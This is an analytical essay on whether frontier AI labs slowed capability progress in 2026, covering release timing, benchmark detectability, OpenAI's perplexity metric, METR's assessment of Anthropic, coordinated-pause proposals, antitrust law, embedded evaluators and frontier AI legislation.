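Rivals weren't the only reason to hurry. Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors on 10 November, the day after it launched Fable 5.2. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 For Advanced Coding* (2026) cites reports that investors were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from as much as $2 trillion earlier. A new flagship would have helped the sale whatever OpenAI was doing. Google had a different reason. In late September, The Information's *Google Nears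 Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described the company as having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, though this description is the outlet's own and doesn't come from anyone who chose the launch date.

Musk was more open, saying on the record that he aimed to overtake a rival. Although he had publicly agreed with Amodei in September, he predicted on 10 November that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). But he also said that Grok 4.8 had taken extra time because engineers had rewritten its software, so technical work may delay even a lab that wants to hurry.

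### Or were the models already finished?

Amodei had written that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," according to TheWrap, but he had not asked labs to stop releasing models. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days later, he again argued that safety should stay ahead of capability.

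Opus 5.5 fits that argument fairly well. Anthropic almost certainly did not train it in ten days, and outside evaluators, including METR, tested it before release. Anthropic said it matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. At the launch, Anthropic also announced that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would follow within weeks, according to Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила дешевшу й потужнішу ШІ-модель Claude Opus 5.5*. Those two launches were therefore not a response to anything rivals did in October or November.

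Other labs also released some capabilities while holding back others. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but sold GPT-6.1 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes that model as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. Google first gave Carbon to a small group of cybersecurity specialists and used the next 13 days to gather feedback and strengthen its safeguards, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Before the September statements, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 but kept back its most powerful reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests, according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

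This defence is weaker for later releases. A model launched in late September was probably almost finished before the statements, but by mid-November the labs had had two months to slow down. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* notes that Google replaced Argon with Neon after only seven weeks. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, so any further training of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the tests that followed it, had to fit into 47 days. That may have been plenty of time for a small upgrade, but would have been very little for a model with new dangers.

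GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model with a High rating for AI self-improvement that OpenAI had released to outsiders, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing the system card. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that OpenAI rated both Astra and Sol Critical for cybersecurity. Releasing a model that is good at AI research can speed up the field directly, because other developers can use it in their own work. OpenAI did at least publish the system card on launch day, so outsiders did not have to wait weeks to read its case for the release, as they had after some earlier launches.

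### Evidence that could settle it

Both explanations predict many launches in the autumn, so counting launches can't show which is right. Both may be right, since a lab can slow the training of its next model while competition pushes it to release the one it has just finished. OpenAI may have done this when it stopped training for 11 days in September and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A launch calendar from before the rival's announcement would be much better evidence of whether competition hurried the release. Suppose OpenAI had planned in October to release GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, then moved the date to 17 November after seeing Fable 5.2 and cut a 30-day test plan to 16 days. That would show that OpenAI had put competition ahead of caution. If it had instead set the November date in October and finished every planned test a week early, the launch would be compatible with the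 lab pacing itself. Staff emails asking for more time, and the replies, would also help, as they did with Bard.

Those records would cover only the release. To find out whether a lab had also slowed its research, an investigator would need to know how much computing power it gave to capability work before and after 12 September, and which training runs it postponed. The employees who spoke to Mills in November came closest to providing inside evidence, but they described models that their companies had not yet released, and Mills does not report that any of those companies moved up a launch because of a rival.

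## Whether the measured pace of progress changed

Outsiders who cannot see a lab's computing records can still test the models it releases. If a pause slowed capability progress, later models should score below the earlier trend. But scores vary for many other reasons, and the effect of a short pause may be too small to detect.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

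The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Another Epoch estimate, which starts from April 2024, is about 15 points a year. In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points, 17 more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year and shows no sign of a slowdown, but most of the year's pauses came too late to affect Astra much.

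The index can register a large and lasting change. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, also by Epoch AI, compared four measures of capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models. If the labs halved their speed for two years, the index would almost certainly show it, but a pause of a few weeks would be much harder to detect.

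### How long a delay would show

At 14.5 points a year, the index rises about 1.7 points in six weeks (14.5 × 6/52). Anthropic's six-week delay would set the index back by that much only if it held up the whole frontier. On the same assumption, OpenAI's two general pauses in RL, which totaled 25 days, would set it back by about 1 point. Each new record model in Epoch AI's data raised the index by more than either amount.

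| Record model | Released | Score | 90% interval | Step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 2.4 |

The record rose by more than six weeks' worth of progress between March and April 2025 only because two labs released models close together. The swings are wider for a single lab. OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the frontier trend in September 2024 and 1.6 months ahead of it by December.

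The intervals give a rough estimate of the shortest detectable delay. They average about 4 points wide in the table, and the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, a later record model, is nearly 7 points wide. Suppose an analyst compares one model from before a delay with one from after it and treats their errors as independent. If the intervals are 4 points wide, the second model would have to fall about 3.4 points below the trend before the analyst could be 95% confident of a real shortfall. If they are 7 points wide, it would have to fall 5.9 points below. At 14.5 points a year, those shortfalls correspond to delays of about three and five months.

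The test would detect a delay of exactly that length only half the time. A delay would have to last four to seven months to have an 80% chance of detection. An analyst with many models could detect shorter delays, but only if the pace was otherwise steady. If the underlying rate rose from 14.5 to 16 points a year, the extra 1.5 points would offset nearly all of a six-week delay within a year.

Changes to the index add to the difficulty. Epoch's tables have given o1 both 142.3 and 142.7 points, a difference almost as large as the progress an 11-day pause could prevent. Aigazine reports a bigger change of method, in which Epoch began counting each model's best result across all its settings. An analyst would have to score the old and new models the same way before drawing conclusions from a small gap.

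So the index cannot show whether the pauses of 2026 slowed AI. Its failure to bend is also no evidence that they were fake.

### Task length is no better at present

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A stricter version of the measure requires an 80% success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026 to include 31 that take people eight hours or more.

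Even so, the best models are now too capable for the test to measure well. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the test can't show how much better its successor is.

Even with better tasks, a short pause would be hard to detect. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a six-week delay would leave a model with a horizon of about 12.6 hours instead of 16, a drop of 21%. METR's correction to its method in March had an effect of similar size, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

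### Measuring pretraining directly

On 22 November OpenAI published a measure that it had previously kept secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that labs should track how well their base models predict unseen data, and set common limits based partly on this measure.

A base model reads a text or program one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. OpenAI's main test uses a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

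The last column below converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

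OpenAI says that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, it also says that its curve accelerated steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly because of automation. Pretraining at OpenAI was therefore speeding up in the same year as its pauses.

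But this is almost no evidence of what the pauses did. OpenAI's two general pauses mainly stopped reinforcement learning, which doesn't change the base model's score. Log-perplexity would be a better test of Anthropic's postponed pretraining run, but Anthropic has not published its scores. thezvi suggests that securities law may make publishing them hard until at least 14 December, when the quiet period after Anthropic's share sale ends.

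### Why outsiders should treat the curve with care

Log-perplexity leaves out much of what makes models useful. As thezvi reads OpenAI's graph, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet Epoch's index rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because OpenAI had learned to train models to reason. In 2026, pretraining progress sped up sharply, but the index kept rising at close to its old rate. An analyst using only one of these measures would have misjudged the pace in at least one of the two periods.

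Labs also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, with a total −ln *p* of 800. If one lab splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their models score 0.80 and 0.62. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, 0.20. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested a measure of this kind.

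Even OpenAI's own models may not be strictly comparable, because the company changed its tokenizer after GPT-4. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. An artefact that produced better scores and a sudden improvement in mathematics at the same time would be strange. Still, OpenAI chose the test data, ran the test and published the result.

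Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement without access to its code. Microsoft had that access and the same tokenizer, so its 0.819 is directly comparable, but it measured only its own model. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI concedes that labs use different data, that the score does not map directly onto particular tasks, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable value.

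Labs could also manipulate the score if a limit depended on it. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says a lab could easily make its score worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be easy, but thinks log-perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

### Models the public has not seen

Epoch's index scores models that outsiders can use, which may be months behind the best ones inside the labs, so it can misstate the pace of research in either direction. If a lab finishes a model on time but withholds it for six months, the index seems to slow while research continues. If a lab stops training for six weeks but releases its finished models six weeks sooner than usual, the index shows no change.

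METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at internal models so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

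METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published report relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

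The acceleration is much clearer with unreleased models included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The estimated size of the acceleration also depends on the assumed starting date. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that growth was 1.86 times the earlier rate if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

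Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A good deal of other training evidently continued during its August pause in riskier RL environments. The models might have been finished sooner without the pause, but METR's figures could not show this. If Anthropic had been progressing at 1.9 times its old rate but stopped all capability work for six weeks, its rate for the year would have been 1.7 times the old one, well inside METR's interval.

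Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He has a point, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the race worse, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove the material.

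An earlier redaction had changed the public's impression. In August Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below two and said the overall factor might plausibly exceed two, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was technically correct, but "about two" would have told readers more. METR's November estimate is newer and should carry more weight than Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling.

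### Chips, money and AI's own work

Even a clear bend in one of these curves would not prove that a lab had slowed deliberately. If a data centre gets its chips or grid connection six weeks late, the training run planned for it may also start six weeks late, and the scores will look the same as they would after a voluntary delay. An analyst would need to rule out shortages before crediting the company with restraint.

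METR saw no evidence that shortages of computing power, data or new methods would seriously limit Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. Thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible limits, so outsiders can't check whether METR missed one.

More spending could hide a slowdown by buying more computing power. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Companies can spend much of that money on chips. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of that acceleration by October 2026,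 though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. OpenAI attributes much less of its own acceleration to automation, but it was describing only pretraining.

By Anthropic's own index, Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is a weak basis for such a forecast, and staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

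Individual speed-ups are a poor guide to Anthropic's overall pace. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

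AI can make individuals 12 times as fast while making their lab only about twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half the work on a model 12-fold but does nothing for the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The whole project then goes only 1.85 times as fast. Automating more of the remaining half would increase the speed considerably.

At 1.9 times its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, Anthropic would have to stop all capability work for about 25 weeks a year to return to that average. Its postponed pretraining run is due to start after a delay of about six weeks, and smaller-scale research has continued throughout.

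## Agreements between companies, competition law and outside checking

If Anthropic stopped capability work for 25 weeks a year while its rivals carried on, it would probably lose its place at the front. It might accept losing that time if its rivals stopped too. Labs could try to arrange this without a law, but they would have to agree on what should trigger the slowdown and check whether everyone complied. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree to.

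### How a coordinated pause would work

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sets out such an arrangement in five steps.

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model turns out to have one, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work of their own.
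4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

A test result triggers the pause, so no lab has to stop while every lab's models pass. The pause lasts until the precautions are good enough, rather than for a fixed time.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get the other developers to pause. They might pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they might sign an agreement in advance. They might all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if it finds a dangerous capability in any of their models. Or a government might force them to pause. Alaga and Schuett think the scheme is promising but warn of practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

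By Amodei's account, Anthropic had its Mythos model in February 2026. Because the model was skilled at exploiting security flaws, the scheme might have required Anthropic to tell its rivals and the rivals to pause related work. Instead, each lab applied its own policy to its own models, and six months later OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A coordinated pause might have delayed Astra, but it could also have stopped much of what the labs were doing, because skill at attacking software comes largely from skill at writing it.

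The scheme also gives labs a reason to test less thoroughly for danger, because a failed test would stop their work. This is a good argument for a shared auditor. Warning the other labs could also backfire, since a rival that ignores the scheme would learn that the capability was achievable.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which is less than a pause. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a series of checkpoints as one form such an agreement might take. A developer whose model reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

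According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk endorsed the essay about an hour after it appeared, Altman within three hours and Hassabis that evening. Hassabis said that "the details need working through", and Berkowitz pointed out that the labs had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Both companies later delayed some training, but each acted alone. At the end of November OpenAI still did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards, so the endorsements had evidently not led to a working agreement.

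On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that labs would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. An industry standard would set the first limit and specify what labs must achieve before passing it, and further limits would follow. The Free Press Journal reports his example of such an achievement, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

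He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which reflects only improvements from pretraining. A lab at the limit could therefore keep improving its models with reinforcement learning unless the standard also covered that. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a good score does not prove a model is accurate. That objection matters less for a safety limit, because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

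Pachocki's ceiling on capability would affect the race differently from Amodei's limit on speed. Suppose the leading lab reaches the ceiling in January, its nearest rival reaches it in April, and the monitoring milestone comes in December. The leader would lose its three-month lead, because both labs would resume from the same level. If both instead had to improve at half their old speed, the lead would double to six months, because the rival would take twice as long to reach the leader's current level. Leaders would probably prefer a speed limit and followers a ceiling, which could make it hard to agree on either.

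Altman and Brockman's post of 30 November proposed that labs limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposed requiring labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

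The two principles include no numbers and no enforcer. OpenAI concedes that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If each lab interpreted the standards for itself, they would have the same weakness as the labs' existing safety policies. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise this. A lab could sincerely make that promise and still race if it believed it could keep control.

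### What US law lets rivals agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact among labs could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million for a criminal violation and imprison executives for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

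A concern for safety may not be a defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs could argue instead that cooperation gives customers AI they can trust. This is a good argument for joint testing, but a weaker one for an agreement to postpone better models, because the main purpose of that agreement is to make the labs compete less.

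In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they accepted a court order forbidding it. A court might be more sympathetic to AI labs that agreed to slow down, because they would be delaying a possible danger rather than a protection against one.

Other kinds of cooperation are safer, as this rough ranking shows.

| What the labs do together | Likely legal risk | Reason |
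|---|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a law that slows them all | Very low | The Supreme Court protects joint lobbying |
| Share warnings about cyberattacks | Low | Federal antitrust agencies approved well-designed sharing in 2014 |
| Test one another's models and publish the results | Low | Customers learn more, and each lab still decides what to build |
| Publish a safety standard that labs may adopt or ignore | Low to moderate | The risk grows if the standard shuts out a competitor |
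| Exchange training plans or launch dates | High | Rivals could use the information to avoid competing |
| Agree to delay models or limit their capability | Highest | The agreement directly restricts what the labs offer |

The top and bottom rows partly explain the labs' interest in legislation. The labs can lawfully join together to ask Congress for a slowdown that they might not be allowed to arrange among themselves.

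Labs already cooperate in some of the safer ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. That same year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to share information about security threats and worrying capabilities.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei thought the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Both may be right, because the antitrust risk depends on what the labs discuss. It is small if they compare test methods but large if they discuss when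 each will start its next training run.

Even a public offer to slow down if others do might cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the marketing company Valassis with using a conference call for investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. The FTC might treat an offer about safety more leniently than one about prices. Labs in an assurance game need to make such conditional offers, but cautious lawyers may tell them not to.

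Four consumers sued within days of the September endorsements. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI) agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

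To win, the consumers must prove an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege more than similar behaviour that the companies might have chosen independently. The labs kept launching models that autumn, which makes it harder to argue that they agreed to hold back. A real slowdown backed by firm promises between the labs would give plaintiffs a much stronger case.

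### What a waiver would do

The mildest form of government protection is a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The process needs no new law, but the department can change its mind, and states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

Labs could get more protection for joint safety research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and it exempts ventures from triple damages if they notify the government. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. The gap is serious for pacing, because the act generally doesn't cover a member's promise to restrict its own research outside the joint venture. Labs could use the act to set up a shared alignment laboratory, but probably not to agree that each would postpone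 its next model.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Informal encouragement from officials would not give companies the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme would not give the companies immunity.

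Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One position that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors was that courts can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. Neither view gives a lab much certainty before it signs an agreement to delay its main product.

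*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek an exemption and new regulations at the same time. By the start of December there was no public sign that the labs had obtained either an exemption or a review letter.

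Smaller companies and outside critics shared Ferguson's suspicion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also suggest how to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

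A slowdown alone would be unlikely to protect the leading labs from competition, because smaller companies could use the time to catch up. The critics have a stronger case if the leading labs also get to write standards that only they can afford to meet. Those labs might also save money on training while their customers kept paying for old models. A government could reduce both dangers by attending the talks, publishing what the labs agree, forbidding any discussion of prices and setting an end date for the exemption from competition law.

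European law is more explicit, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it forbids. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The treaty allows agreements whose benefits consumers share, as long as they restrict competition no more than necessary and do not eliminate it. Labs would have to show that their agreement met these conditions even if the United States gave them a waiver.

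### How labs could check one another

A lawful agreement would still need checking. Suppose several labs agree to use no more than 30% of their computing power for capability research. Evaluators would need a complete list of each lab's chips, including rented ones, which they could compare with bills from cloud providers. Computing records would show how much computing power each job used, but not always its purpose. A lab could use 40% for capability research and report only 30% by labelling the rest as safety research. To catch this, evaluators would have to read code and question staff. They might still miss a new training method if it came from a few small experiments.

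Evaluators with this much access will also learn the lab's most valuable secrets. If the same team inspected every lab, it could tell the other labs only whether each one had kept to the limit. This would protect trade secrets and lower the legal risk, since the labs would not be exchanging their plans directly. But this arrangement alone would not make an agreement to restrict research lawful.

### The access promised and the access given

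In September, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who would verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. According to NDTV Profit, the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings independently, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions.

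Citing a company update, Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Thezvi welcomed this but thought the labs had not given evaluators full employee-like access. He blamed the difficulty and expense of protecting intellectual property, not bad faith.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed is the best public example of what such access can produce. Anthropic redacted it heavily, which gives outsiders reason to doubt that the restrictions were as limited as Amodei promised. But the assessment began a month before he made that promise, so it is an imperfect test of whether Anthropic kept it.

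It was also a small operation, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. The nuclear industry sent about 20 inspectors for four weeks, or about 80 weeks of work, to examine a single site. Two and a half evaluators could look closely at a few questions, but they could not monitor a company of 5,300 people.

Evaluators who stayed on site at OpenAI could have checked the fixes that METR and Redwood Research had not verified when they published their pilot review. On-site evaluators would also notice sooner if a lab broke a pacing agreement, which is why Fudenberg and Koh recommend them.

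Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors represent the state, which can demand documents and punish a bank that refuses, whereas METR needs a lab's permission to work inside it. Legal powers do not guarantee independence, though. David Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the financial crisis, found that the New York Fed's supervisors were often too deferential to banks. Evaluators have even more reason to defer to a lab that can remove them.

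### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* says the accord sets out four layers of oversight and emphasises self-regulation. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Altman says the labs also agreed to set standards and best practices for safety.

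Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. None of these reported terms commits a company to delay training or a release. The accord does include Meta and xAI, which most outside assessments grade lower on safety than Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor could at least reveal whether Meta's and xAI's internal controls work. But Microsoft, which trains its own large models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese lab.

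The accord seems to have had little effect on what the signatories did next. Amodei notes that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit such evaluators. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models two days after the signing, and Meta and Google later launched new models. These actions do not breach the reported terms, which shows how little the accord requires.

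The promised standards were also slow to appear. Almost eight weeks after the signing, Altman was still suggesting that "a discussion about the use of perplexity" could further the accord's goals. Eight days later, Amodei asked for legislation requiring embedded evaluators and limits on pace.

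## Laws and orders that can stop training or release

When Amodei asked for legislation on 30 November 2026, the European Union and three American states had already passed laws on frontier AI. Most of these laws require labs to disclose what they are doing. The EU law also lets officials take a model off the market, but it gives them no power over the training run that produced it.

### What the laws let officials do

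The table includes one bill, California's SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025.

| Law | What officials can do | Block a release? | Halt training? | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demand documents, test models, fine a lab up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | No | August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Require safety policies, reports on new models and incident reports; seek up to $1 million per violation | No | No | January 2026 |
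| California SB 813 (bill) | Authorise private bodies to certify models | No | No | Introduced in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Require similar disclosures; seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Require disclosure of safety procedures, tests and incidents, by Amodei's description | Not in his description | Not in his description | Passed in early 2026 |

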